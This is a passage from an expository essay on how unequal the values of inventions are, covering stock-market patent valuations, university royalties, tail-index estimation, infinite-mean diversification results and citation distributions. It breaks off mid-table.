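If a company's share price rises when it receives a patent, the rise is evidence of what investors expect the patent to earn. Unlike survey respondents, who estimate the value of their own patents, investors back their estimates with money. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses share-price reactions to estimate a dollar value for each of 1.8 million US patents that public companies received between 1926 and 2010.

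The results are ex ante private values, and they cover far more patents than any survey. However, most of the inequality in these estimates comes from differences between companies, and the method reveals very little about how much one company's patents differ in value.

### From a share price to a patent value

The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes a list of them the same day. Kogan and colleagues found that investors trade more of a company's shares than usual after it receives a patent, mostly in the first two days. They therefore measured the return on the company's shares from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the stock market's return.

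The remainder, R, combines the effect of the patent with noise from everything else that happened to the company in those three days. To separate the two, the economists had to assume a distribution for each. They used a bell curve centred on zero for the noise and only the right-hand half of such a curve, known as a truncated normal distribution, for the patent's effect, because a patent cannot be worth less than nothing.

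They also needed to know how large the patent's part of the return typically is relative to the noise. News about patents should make returns more variable, so they compared squared returns on grant days and other days for the same company in the same year. Squared returns were about 1.5% higher on grant days. From this they calculated that patents account for a share s = 0.0145 of the average squared return around a grant, and they used this share for every company and year. The standard deviation of the noise, n, varies by company and year, and they estimated it from each company's own returns.

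The expected value of the patent's part, given the return R, is then

s × R + √s × n × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = √s × R/n

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the fraction of the area under the curve to the left of z. The first term assigns 1.45% of the return to the patent. The second term keeps the estimate above zero even if the share price falls.

Kogan and colleagues converted this "filtered" return into dollars by multiplying it by the company's market capitalisation, the total value of its shares, on the day before the grant. They then divided by the number of patents the company received that day and by 0.44. About 56% of applications succeed, so they reasoned that the share price already included 56% of the patent's value and the grant added only the other 44%.

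For example, Amazon received a patent on 13 November 2001 for using electronic shopping carts to generate personal recommendations. Its shares rose 34% in two days, which added $900 million to a market capitalisation of about $2.65 billion. If this was Amazon's only patent that day, the 34% is net of the market's return, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10%, then z is 0.41. The first term is 0.49% and the second is 0.67%, so the filtered return is 1.16%, or $31 million. Dividing by 0.44 gives a patent value of $70 million.

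The share price reaction has little influence on the estimate. The same calculation would have given $58 million if Amazon's share price had not moved, and $48 million if it had fallen by 34%. Kogan and colleagues searched news sources and found no other event likely to explain Amazon's rise. By their reasoning, if the patent caused the whole rise, it was worth about $2 billion, almost 30 times the filtered estimate.

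### The estimated values

The table gives the distribution that Kogan and colleagues found across all 1.8 million patents. Each column is ranked separately.

| | Three-day return | Filtered return | Patent value, millions of 1982 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −3.55% | 0.16% | 0.11 |
| 25th percentile | −1.67% | 0.20% | 0.73 |
| Median | −0.09% | 0.27% | 3.22 |
| 75th percentile | 1.62% | 0.37% | 9.09 |
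| 90th percentile | 3.82% | 0.53% | 22.09 |
| 95th percentile | 5.73% | 0.68% | 38.20 |
| 99th percentile | 11.49% | 1.07% | 121.39 |
| Mean | 0.07% | 0.32% | 10.36 |

The upper half of the patent values is close to a lognormal. On a log scale, the 99th percentile of a lognormal is 2.33 standard deviations (σ) above the median. Here that distance is ln(121.39/3.22) = 3.63, so σ is about 1.56. The 90th and 95th percentiles both give 1.50, and the ratio of the mean to the median gives 1.53. The lower half is more spread out, with a σ of 2.2 to 2.7, but contains little of the total value.

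With σ = 1.5, the top tenth of patents would hold 59% of the value. This is similar to the renewal estimates for Britain and Germany and well below the 81% implied by the PatVal survey. Some gap is expected because the stock-market values are ex ante and the survey's are ex post.

The typical value looks too high, and Kogan and colleagues accept that their average seems "a bit high" compared with the PatVal answers. Public companies may own better patents, but the table suggests another cause. If the noise averages zero, the mean return and the mean filtered return should be equal, but the mean return is 0.07% and the mean filtered return is 0.32%. The higher figure results from using a truncated normal distribution, which turns any extra variability on grant days into extra average value. When Kogan and colleagues let the underlying normal distribution have a centre other than zero, the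 median patent value fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million.

Dividing by 0.44 may also inflate the values. Before late 2000, the patent office kept applications secret until it granted them. If investors knew nothing about an application, the share price did not yet reflect any of its value, so the reaction did not need scaling up. Kogan and colleagues assumed that investors did know, because companies often publicise new products and the patents they have applied for.

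The US patent office now publishes most applications within 18 months of filing. Wang (2023), in *Valuation of Patents using Stock Market Responses*, found that an application's chance of success falls the longer it waits after publication. A late grant is a bigger surprise, so the price reaction needs less scaling up to estimate the patent's value. Ignoring this overstated the average value by more than 50%. Investors may also learn a great deal before the grant. Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025), in *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions*, found that drug companies' share prices react almost as much to the publication of an application as to the grant.

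These problems affect the average more than the log spread. In Wang's revised estimates, the top fifth of patents still account for more than 80% of the value. A lognormal distribution with that share would have a σ of about 1.7.

### Company size and volatility

The 99th percentile of the filtered return is only four times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, whereas for dollar values it is 38 times the median. The extra spread in dollar values comes from multiplying the filtered return by market capitalisation and dividing by the number of patents granted that day.

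Even the filtered returns mostly reflect how volatile the company's shares are. When R is zero, the formula gives about 0.096 × n, so a company whose shares are twice as volatile gets twice the filtered return. If the shares rise sharply over the three days, with R at two standard deviations of the noise, the estimate is only 12% higher than when R is zero.

In Kogan and colleagues' regressions, a patent's value depends heavily on the company that received it. Citations, together with the patent's technology and year, explain 21% of the variation in log value. Adding the company's market capitalisation raises this to 71%, and allowing a separate average for each company in each year raises it to 95%. Only the remaining 5% is left for differences between patents that the same company received in the same year.

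The *Online Appendix to “Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation and Growth”* also sorts companies into fifths by market capitalisation. The average value per patent was $0.3 million in the smallest fifth and $19.1 million in the largest. An index of citations per patent hardly differed between the fifths, ranging from 2.2 to 2.5. If large companies' patents really are 60 times as valuable, it is apparently not because other inventors build on them more often.

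Part of this difference is probably real, because a company with large sales can earn more from the same improvement. The increase in volatility on grant days was also similar for companies of different sizes, except the smallest, which supports using one value of s across size groups. But with a single s, companies with volatile shares are automatically assigned higher patent values, whatever the cause of the volatility. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) advises against using the estimates to compare patents across companies or industries. It adds that the chance of grant may differ between companies too.

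The method gives the same value to every patent a company receives on the same day, even if one is a breakthrough and another is trivial. This affects most patents, since just 13.6% of those in Wang's data were the only patent their owner received that day. Arora and colleagues describe an alternative by Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer, who divide the day's total value among the patents according to publicly known signs of each one's quality.

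An IBM patent from 2001 covers a system for reserving the toilet on an aeroplane. IBM later let it lapse. Kogan and colleagues write that their method would give the patent little value because IBM's shares fell slightly after the grant. But under their formula, a slight fall would leave the estimate nearly as high as if the shares had not moved. Any other patents IBM received that day would get the same value.

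### Why the best patents look too cheap

Arora and colleagues show that the estimates understate the most valuable patents and overstate the least valuable ones, even if every assumption in the model is correct. Many different patent values could lie behind the same three-day return, and the formula gives the average of them, weighted by their probability. Averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. The estimates therefore have the right mean but vary too little:

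variance of true values = variance of estimates + average variance that remains once R is known

In a simulation by Arora and colleagues, the variance of the estimated patent values was an order of magnitude smaller than that of the true values. The estimates understate the variance even more in the actual data, because patents account for only 1.45% of the average squared return there, compared with about 12.5% in the simulation. The variance of a truncated normal is 0.36 times its average square, so patent values contribute about 0.36 × 1.45%, or 0.5%, of the variance of returns. Because the returns are so noisy, the estimates for one company in one year would then capture only about 0.5% of the variance in the true values.

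This makes groups of patents look more alike than they are. Arora and colleagues compared large and small teams of inventors using 1.4 million patents from 1980 to 2019. With the original method, the average large-team patent was worth 12% more. When they extended the method to let the two groups have different distributions, the gap grew to 35%. With controls for company, technology and year, the gap was 2.5% under the original method and 26% under the extended one.

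The low variance also makes the estimates poor evidence about the shape of the tail. The truncated normal has an even thinner tail than the exponential. Under it, the most valuable tenth of a company's grant days would account for only 26% of the value of its patents that year, and a day worth ten times the average would practically never occur. The published values therefore have a heavy tail even though, by assumption, the patent returns of each company taken separately do not.

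Kogan and colleagues tested other assumptions. In one version the patent's part of the return follows an exponential distribution. In another, both the patent's part and the noise follow Cauchy distributions. A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped but has a power-law tail with an index of 1, so the mean of its positive half is infinite. Its variance is infinite too, which ruled out estimating s in the usual way, and the economists kept nearly the same figure as before. Here are the resulting patent values, in millions of 1982 dollars:

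| | Truncated normal | Exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 10.4 | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| 99th percentile | 121 | 150 | 60 |
| 99th percentile divided by median | 37.7 | 38.1 | 39.5 |

The values rise or fall together, while their relative spread barely changes. The filtered returns in the exponential and Cauchy versions also correlate at 84% to 89% with the original ones. Kogan and colleagues reasonably conclude that their main results don't depend much on the choice of distribution. But this also means the estimates cannot be used to tell which tail is closer to the truth, since assuming an extremely thin tail for patent values gives almost the same set of estimates as assuming an infinite mean.

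The σ of 1.5 therefore mostly measures how much companies differ in size, volatility and number of patents. Real differences in value between one company's patents would add to it. If those differences also had a log spread of 1.5 and were independent of the company, the total would be √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1, about the same as in PatVal. But the true total could also be below 1.5, because the method may exaggerate the differences between companies.

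### Where the estimates remain useful

Arora and colleagues recommend against using the method's estimates to study which kinds of patent are worth more, but they find that the estimates work well for predicting other things, such as whether a patent's owner will renew it. If the model's assumptions hold, using the estimates as a predictor does not bias a regression, because their errors are correlated with the true values but not with the estimates themselves. The regression's standard errors are too small, but researchers can correct them by re-estimating the regression on many random resamples of the data.

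In such a regression, patents whose estimated value was one standard deviation higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to stay in force for the full term. Unfiltered share-price returns were not clearly related to renewal, presumably because they are so noisy.

Kogan and colleagues also checked whether the grant date itself contains any information. They gave each patent a random date within the year of its grant, recalculated all the values, and repeated this 500 times. Within a company and year, the link between value and later citations averaged zero with the random dates. With the true dates, the link was clearly positive but very small, as one extra citation went with only about 0.1% more value.

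The economists were mainly interested in totals for whole companies, where some of the errors in individual patent values cancel out. When the total value of a company's new patents, relative to its assets, was one standard deviation higher, the company grew by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over the next five years, depending on whether they measured growth by profits, output, capital or employment. A similar increase among its competitors was associated with 2.7% to 5.1% less growth for the company.

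## Licence royalties and a tail index below one

University accounts record the royalties that companies pay to license the university's inventions. Because these are actual payments for particular inventions, researchers can look directly at the most valuable ones, without relying on owners' estimates or deriving values from share prices.

Between 1977 and 1995, Harvard University's licensing office managed 118 "bundles" of related patents. Scherer and colleagues report that the top tenth, about 12 bundles, earned 84% of the royalties. Royalties measure only the university's part of a bundle's ex post private value, because the licensee keeps some of the profit. The bundles also differ in age, which makes the royalties look more unequal than they would over the full lives of the patents. A bundle licensed in 1994, for example, had little time to earn anything by 1995.

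### Eight sets of returns

Harvard's royalties are one of the eight datasets that Scherer and Harhoff compared. The others cover royalties at six American research universities, two large sets of venture-capital investments in start-ups, the shares of technology companies after they went public, profits from new drugs, and the German and American patents from the survey of full-term patents. The most valuable tenth took between 48% and 93% of the returns:

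| Returns measured | Items | Top 10% share | Slope of the upper part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German full-term patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American-owned full-term patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' royalties, each year 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
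| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

For the last column, Scherer and colleagues plotted each dataset on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line to the most valuable items. They aimed to use the top quarter, but used more where the data came in bands and only about the top tenth of the German patents. If that part of the data were exactly Pareto, the slope would estimate the tail index α. The slope is below one for everything except drugs, which would make the mean infinite.

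Drug values may be less unequal because several patents often protect one drug, so each drug's value combines the value of those patents. The drug estimates also apply the same profit margin to every product's sales, which understates the inequality if best-sellers have higher margins.

A low slope does not prove that a distribution is Pareto. In every dataset where Scherer and colleagues had individual values, the points followed a curve that steepened towards the top, as a lognormal does. Scherer had already judged the university, drug and start-up returns to be closer to lognormal than to Pareto in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996).

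*How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a later and more extreme figure for start-ups. Around 1% of founders in a sample from Y Combinator, a programme that funds new companies, held 80% of the equity. The top 1% would hold that share under a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.05, or a lognormal with a log spread of about 3.2.

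### The Hill estimator

Silverberg and Verspagen studied the Harvard royalties with a method designed for tails, the Hill estimator. It relies on a convenient property of the Pareto distribution. If values above some threshold u are Pareto, then ln(X/u), the logarithm of each value divided by the threshold, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The estimator averages these logarithms over the k values above the threshold and inverts the result:

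α ≈ k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)]

Suppose that five licences earn royalties of 100, 40, 20, 12 and 5, in thousands of dollars, and that the smallest serves as the threshold:

| Royalty | Divided by 5 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 0.88 |

The logarithms add up to 7.34 and average 1.83, so the estimate of α is 1/1.83, or about 0.55. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a formula that also counts the threshold item, whose logarithm is zero, so it divides the sum by five instead of four and gives an estimate of 0.68. The two estimates converge as the sample grows, but the gap between them here is a reason to be cautious about estimates from small samples.

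Because the estimator uses logarithms, a single huge value changes the estimate only moderately. If the best licence had earned 1,000 instead of 100, the average royalty would have risen from 35 to 215, while the estimate of α would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.41.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly α/√k, which is half the estimate with four values above the threshold. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 1.2, so these five royalties are compatible with both a finite and an infinite mean.

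The error shrinks slowly with more data. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, put it at about 25% for 20 observations. They had no good data on the returns to research, so they used film revenues instead, arguing that both depend on talent, investment and luck. In 1993 the highest-earning film, *Jurassic Park*, took $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place. They estimated a tail index of 1.3 for that year's top hundred films and about 1.5 for the biggest successes of each year from 1977 to 1994. Those values imply a finite mean and an infinite variance, but films are only loosely comparable to inventions.

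### Where the tail begins

The Hill estimator assumes that values above a threshold follow a Pareto distribution, and the analyst has to choose that threshold. A high threshold leaves few observations and therefore a large random error, while a low one includes ordinary items that may follow a different distribution, which biases the estimate.

The usual aid for choosing k is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every value of k. A flat stretch suggests that the data there are Pareto. In Chen and Wang's example of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot levels off at around the top 5% of fires, with an index of 0.85. Plots of some other data, such as AT&T's share prices, have no flat stretch. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of a sample. For Harvard's 118 bundles, that would mean between one and six observations.

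Silverberg and Verspagen used a procedure that chooses the threshold from the data. This prevents a researcher from picking the threshold that gives the most striking result, but it does not make up for a small sample.

The disagreement over the German patents is also about the threshold. Sanditov (2005) reports in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* that the survey's researchers found that a lognormal fitted best when they defined the tail as all values above 23,000 marks. That threshold is not much more than each patent had already cost in renewal fees. Silverberg and Verspagen argue that a Pareto fits better if the threshold is chosen correctly. Both findings can be correct, because a distribution may have a lognormal body and a Pareto tail.

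### Money and citations have different tails

In a 2007 journal article, Silverberg and Verspagen estimated tail indices of about 0.7 for financial returns and between 3 and 5 for patent citations. The financial returns include the Harvard royalties and the Dutch and British survey answers, which came in bands and needed a different estimator. The citation data came from the European and American patent offices and from a small set of patents on CT scanners.

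With a tail index of 0.7, about 62% of the patents above any threshold are also above twice that threshold, compared with only 6% for an index of 4. Because patent citations have an index of 4, their mean and variance are finite, and their largest values are far less extreme than the largest monetary values.

The tail indices for citations stayed roughly constant over time, though the American ones rose somewhat in the latest periods. The American indices were also clearly lower than the European ones, so the tail depends on which institution collects the data, even for the same kind of measure.

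The two tail indices may differ because the largest payoffs depend on things that citations barely reflect, such as the size of the market. A drug can sell to millions of patients, but only later patents in related fields are likely to cite it. It is less plausible that a patent's monetary value rises with a fixed power of its citations. That power would have to be about 4/0.7, or nearly 6, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth around 50 times as much.

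Sanditov proposes a model of how citations become unequal. Each new citation goes to a patent with a probability proportional to v₀ + c, where c is the number of citations the patent already has and v₀ is a starting value that all patents share. If v₀ is 1, a patent with nine citations is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a patent with none. Sanditov reports that the model, which also has a non-linear version, fits both European and American patent citations surprisingly well. Favouring patents that are already highly cited does not necessarily produce a power law. In the linear version, with a fixed group of patents that all start equal, the far tail declines exponentially.

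### What an index of 0.7 would mean

Suppose the values of inventions follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the number of inventions above it by 10^0.7, or about five. There are a fifth as many inventions between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 million and $10 million, but each is worth ten times as much on average, so the higher range contains twice as much value in total. The total doubles again with each further tenfold range, without limit, so the mean is infinite.

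The average of an actual sample therefore keeps rising as the sample grows. The best of n inventions typically lies near the level that one invention in n exceeds, which is n^(1/0.7) times the minimum. If the minimum is $10,000, the best of 100 inventions is worth about $7 million and the best of 1,000 about $190 million. The total grows at the same rate as the largest item:

10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27

Ten times as many inventions are therefore typically worth about 27 times as much in total, so the average value per invention rises 2.7-fold. The total grows slowly for a long time and then jumps when an exceptional invention arrives.

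One invention also dominates the total, however many there are. In a large sample, the second most valuable invention is worth on average 41% as much as the most valuable one, and the third 24% as much. If we add up all the inventions in this way, the expected ratio of the total to the largest item tends to

1 / (1 − α) = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

When the tail index is below one, the largest invention can account for a substantial share of total royalties, whether the sample contains a thousand inventions or a million. If the mean were finite, that share would shrink towards zero as the sample grew.

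When the tail index is below one, the top tenth's share of total value also grows with sample size. With an index of 0.7, that share would typically be roughly 85% among 100 inventions and 94% among 1,000, and it would approach 100% in still larger samples. The Harvard figure of 84% for 118 bundles fits this pattern well, but a lognormal distribution could also produce it.

### Why diversification fails

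An investor who spreads money over many independent projects normally gets a more predictable return, because no single project has much effect on the average. If the returns have a finite variance, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of projects, so with a hundred projects it is a tenth of what it would be with one.

With a tail index of 0.7, a single project matters however large the portfolio is. In a large portfolio, the 90th percentile of the best project's value is about 80 times the 10th percentile. This ratio is the same for 1,000 projects as for 100,000, so adding projects tends to make the best one more valuable but doesn't make its value any more predictable in relative terms.

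The eight datasets include 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. Scherer and colleagues calculated the return on a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each, with the money held in the NASDAQ stock index before the company's flotation and after any exit. By the end of 1995, the $110,000 would have grown to $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 it would have reached in the index alone. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of the final amount. The other 107 investments would have ended about a third below the index.

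This does not make diversification a bad idea. For profits with an infinite mean, it is better than it is in the ordinary case. The average of ten projects exceeds some very high level x if any one of them exceeds 10x, and the chance of that is about

10 × (10x)^(−α) = 10^(1 − α) × x^(−α)

A single project's return per dollar exceeds x with probability x^(−α). The portfolio is about twice as likely as the single project to reach a very high return per dollar when α = 0.7, but only about a third as likely when α = 1.5.

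*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a much stronger result for independent Pareto values with infinite means. A weighted average of several values is more likely than a single value to exceed any given level above the minimum, not just very high ones. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any two portfolios of identical projects, showing that the more evenly spread one is always better. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, including a gambler who enjoys risk. This is impossible with a finite mean, because both portfolios then have the same expected return, so neither can be better at every level.

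The conclusion reverses for losses, so an insurer that shares infinite-mean disaster risks with other insurers is more likely to suffer a loss above any given size. The same mathematics implies that a venture-capital fund should hold many start-ups and that an insurer should avoid pooling earthquake risks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this result could explain why venture-capital firms, which are not obviously risk-averse, still invest in so many companies.

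Statisticians are now looking for other distributions that behave this way. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) goes beyond the Pareto family, and *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) studies distributions that can be split into any number of independent, identical parts. The 2026 paper traces the idea that diversification can backfire to Eugene Fama's 1965 work. Chen and colleagues cite Silverberg and Verspagen's estimates as a reason to take infinite-mean profits seriously, but these theorems add no new evidence that the value of inventions follows such a distribution.

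### A ceiling on value

No invention can be worth more than all the money in the world, so its expected value must be finite. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that an infinite-mean model can still fit the available data better than the alternatives. A calculation shows why this limit on value may make little practical difference.

Take the Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $10,000, and suppose that any invention above a ceiling is worth exactly the ceiling. These are the resulting means:

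| Ceiling | Mean value | Chance of reaching the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4.2 million | 1 in 79,000 |
| $1 trillion | $8.4 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| $10 trillion | $16.7 million | 1 in 2 million |

The mean is finite, but it doubles each time the ceiling rises tenfold, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. A sample of a few thousand inventions would probably contain none that reached the ceiling, so the sample average would behave almost exactly as if the mean were infinite. Chen and colleagues also show that a more diversified portfolio keeps its advantage under a ceiling, up to a level that depends on the ceiling's height.

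*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions a gentler option, attaching a thinner tail to the distribution at some high level, but this also requires a guess about where the thinner tail begins. The ceiling argument therefore rules out a literally infinite mean but doesn't give forecasters its actual value.

### A lognormal that looks like a power law

A stronger objection is that the data may really be lognormal, since a wide lognormal can pass for a power law, as Sornette and Zajdenweber also warn. The Hill estimator does not avoid this problem. Here is what it would give, on average, in a very large sample from a lognormal with σ = 2, whose mean is finite:

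| Part of the sample used | Estimated tail index | Items this would leave in a sample of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.63 | 59 |
| Top fifth | 0.90 | 24 |
| Top tenth | 1.06 | 12 |
| Top 5% | 1.20 | 6 |
| Top 1% | 1.48 | 1 |

The estimated tail index rises from 0.90 to 1.20 as the threshold increases, which would reveal the lognormal in a large enough sample. But with 118 items, the top 5% contains only six, and the estimate based on them has an error of more than 40%, so the increase would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

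These estimates are inversely proportional to σ. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 2.3, the top tenth holds 84% of the value, as at Harvard, and the estimated tail index over the top quarter is about 0.73. Scherer and colleagues found a slope of 0.71 for the top quarter of the Harvard royalties. The Harvard data therefore look much as they would if royalties were lognormal, with a finite mean.

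Scherer and colleagues also simulated 100 companies whose share prices grew by about 1% a month on average. Monthly growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points, the average they had measured for real technology companies. The resulting values were nearly lognormal, with a σ of about 2 after ten years. By then, the top ten companies held 67% of the value, and the line through the top 25 had a slope of 1.00.

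That slope had been 2.29 after two years and 1.23 after four. It fell because random growth keeps widening the spread, even when the way companies grow stays the same. Among 53 real companies that survived until 1995, including Microsoft, the slope for the top 13 similarly fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 eight years later. For this kind of data, a measured tail index may reflect how long the researcher waited more than any underlying constant.

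The logarithms of the real companies' values in 1995 were also close to a bell curve in symmetry and tail weight. But 53 companies are too few to show much about how likely another Microsoft is.

Random growth does not fully explain the unequal returns from inventions. Scherer and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the risk of failure creates the inequality. In the records of 16 industrial companies, a project had on average a 57% chance of technical success. Projects that succeeded technically had a 65% chance of reaching the market, and those that reached it had a 74% chance of earning an adequate return. When these chances were varied between projects with the same profit potential, the top tenth earned only 24% of the profits, so the risk of failure was evidently not enough to create the observed inequality.

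A more detailed model then added rival firms, price competition and obsolescence. It came closest to the real data when markets differed greatly in size and the number of competitors did not rise with the size of the prize. In that case, the top tenth of first innovators earned up to 55% of all first innovators' profits, about the same share as the top tenth of drugs but far less than the top tenth of patents. Part of the heavy tail of monetary value may therefore come from differences between markets rather than in the quality of inventions.

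### What data would settle the question

Suppose that a lognormal with σ = 2 and a Pareto with α = 0.9 agree about the threshold of the top fifth. They also give nearly the same Hill estimate above it. This is how often each expects an invention to exceed a multiple of that threshold:

| Multiple of the threshold | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Pareto tail, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 320 |
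| 1,000 | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

A researcher could tell a Pareto distribution from a lognormal by estimating the tail index at higher and higher thresholds. The Pareto estimate would stay at 0.9, while the lognormal estimate would reach 1.20 for the top 5%. That difference is about twice the standard error when the top 5% contains 64 inventions, which requires a sample of nearly 1,300. A sample of two or three thousand would give a more dependable answer.

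The test becomes much harder if the Pareto tail begins only at the top 0.1%, because a researcher would then need around 50,000 inventions to have 50 in the tail. Whatever its size, the sample must also include exact values for the largest successes without over-representing them, and it must follow each invention for long enough to capture most of its earnings.

None of the datasets on monetary value meets all these conditions. PatVal is large enough, but its values are inventors' estimates in broad bands. The Harvard records give exact payments but cover too few inventions. The six universities have several hundred bundles a year, but their figures cover single years of income rather than the whole life of a licence. Complete royalty histories from a few dozen large universities could provide enough cases for the simpler test, but they would cover only inventions that a university had licensed.

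## Citations to scientific papers

Citation databases come much closer than royalty records to providing the data needed to determine the shape of a tail. They cover hundreds of thousands of papers, record citations for decades, and give exact counts for even the most cited papers. Citations measure scientific influence instead of money, so they can't replace the missing royalty histories, but they allow a proper test of a power law against a lognormal.

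### The first power laws

In 1965 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price reported that the number of papers with exactly n citations in a year falls as 1/n^2.5 to 1/n^3. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (Price, 1976) discusses this result further. The tail index, which describes papers with at least n citations, is one lower than Price's exponents, so his range corresponds to a tail index of 1.5 to 2.

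In *How Popular is Your Paper?* (1998), the physicist Sidney Redner studied 783,339 papers from 1981 and their 6.7 million citations up to June 1997. About 47% of the papers had no citations and 81% had ten or fewer, while 64 had more than 1,000 and one had 8,907. When Redner ranked the papers by citations, the top 12,000 fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a slope equivalent to a tail index of about 2.1. Fitting the histogram directly gave an index of 1.6 to 1.8.

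Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, counted citations between 353,268 papers in one family of physics journals and found a different shape from the one he had found in another dataset seven years earlier. On log-log axes, the curve steepened everywhere instead of settling into a straight line, and a lognormal fitted most of it well. The fitted curve's local slope is equivalent to a tail index of 1.1 at ten citations, 1.9 at 100 and 2.6 at 1,000.

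### One curve for many fields

Citation counts are hard to compare across fields because biologists cite far more than engineers do. A 1999 paper in developmental biology is about 50 times as likely to have 100 citations as one in aerospace engineering. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) dealt with this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times).

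After this adjustment, the 20 combinations of field and year they studied fell on nearly the same curve, a lognormal with σ² = 1.3, or a log spread of 1.14. Here are some of the fields. The last column is the level that a lognormal with this log spread implies one paper in the field would exceed:

| Field, papers from 1999 | Papers | Average citations | Log spread | Top paper, as a multiple of the average | Lognormal estimate |
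|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | 1,070 | 5.7 | 1.18 | 17 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 8,440 | 6.0 | 1.14 | 32 | 35 |
| Cybernetics | 704 | 8.5 | 1.14 | 12 | 16 |
| Anesthesiology | 3,472 | 13.3 | 1.34 | 21 | 26 |
| Microbiology | 9,761 | 21.5 | 1.00 | 37 | 36 |
| Developmental biology | 2,982 | 38.7 | 1.14 | 13 | 25 |

With a log spread of 1.14, the top tenth of papers receive 44% of the citations. The value of patents is much more unequal, with most estimates of the top tenth's share between about 50% and 90%. Robin Hanson uses the similarity between fields to reason about how lumpy AI progress is.

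The lognormal leaves out papers with no citations. Radicchi and colleagues report that including these papers only slightly changed the field averages, but uncited papers matter more in other data. If 47% of papers had no citations, as in Redner's 1981 data, and the rest followed this lognormal, the top tenth of all papers would receive 60% of the citations.

The curve is also less universal than the paper's title suggests. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) repeated the comparison on a large scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found that many fields have fairly similar distributions but quite a few do not. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives log spreads of 1 to 1.2 for lognormal fits to different journals, fields and institutions. But *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics* reports an average of 14.6 citations and a median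 of 2.3 in a high-energy physics database that also includes preprints. A lognormal with that ratio of average to median would have a log spread of 1.9.

### Testing a power law against a lognormal

Papers from one field and year are too few to reveal a power law that starts in the top 1%. Even in mathematics, the top 1% contains only 84 papers. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, developed a test for larger datasets and applied it to Redner's papers from 1981. It has three steps:

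1. Fit a power law above every possible threshold, using maximum likelihood, and keep the threshold at which the fitted curve is closest to the data. The distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.
2. Generate thousands of artificial datasets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and measure its distance in the same way. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets that lie further from their own power law than the real data do. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
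3. Fit a lognormal to the same tail and compare how probable each distribution makes the data. A second p-value shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The third step is necessary because data can pass the second and still fit another distribution just as well.

For the 415,229 papers with at least one citation, the best threshold was 160 citations, which left 3,455 papers (0.8%) in the tail. The tail index was 2.16, with a standard error of 0.06. The power law passed the second step with p = 0.20. In the third, the lognormal fit very slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.89). Clauset and colleagues also had difficulty telling the two distributions apart in most of the 24 datasets they studied, which ranged from earthquakes to book sales. They could rule out the lognormal in only one.

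This result does not mean that the lognormal for ordinary papers also describes the most successful ones, because the test allows the lognormal to take whatever median and log spread suit the tail. A rough calculation shows how far the ordinary curve extends. Average citations in the 1999 fields studied by Radicchi and colleagues had a log spread of about 0.6, so pooling such fields would give a total log spread of √(1.14² + 0.6²), or 1.29. The table compares a lognormal with this spread and the right average with Redner's counts, and with a power law that starts from the actual number above 200:

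| Citations | Actual papers | Power law, α = 2.16 | Lognormal, σ = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
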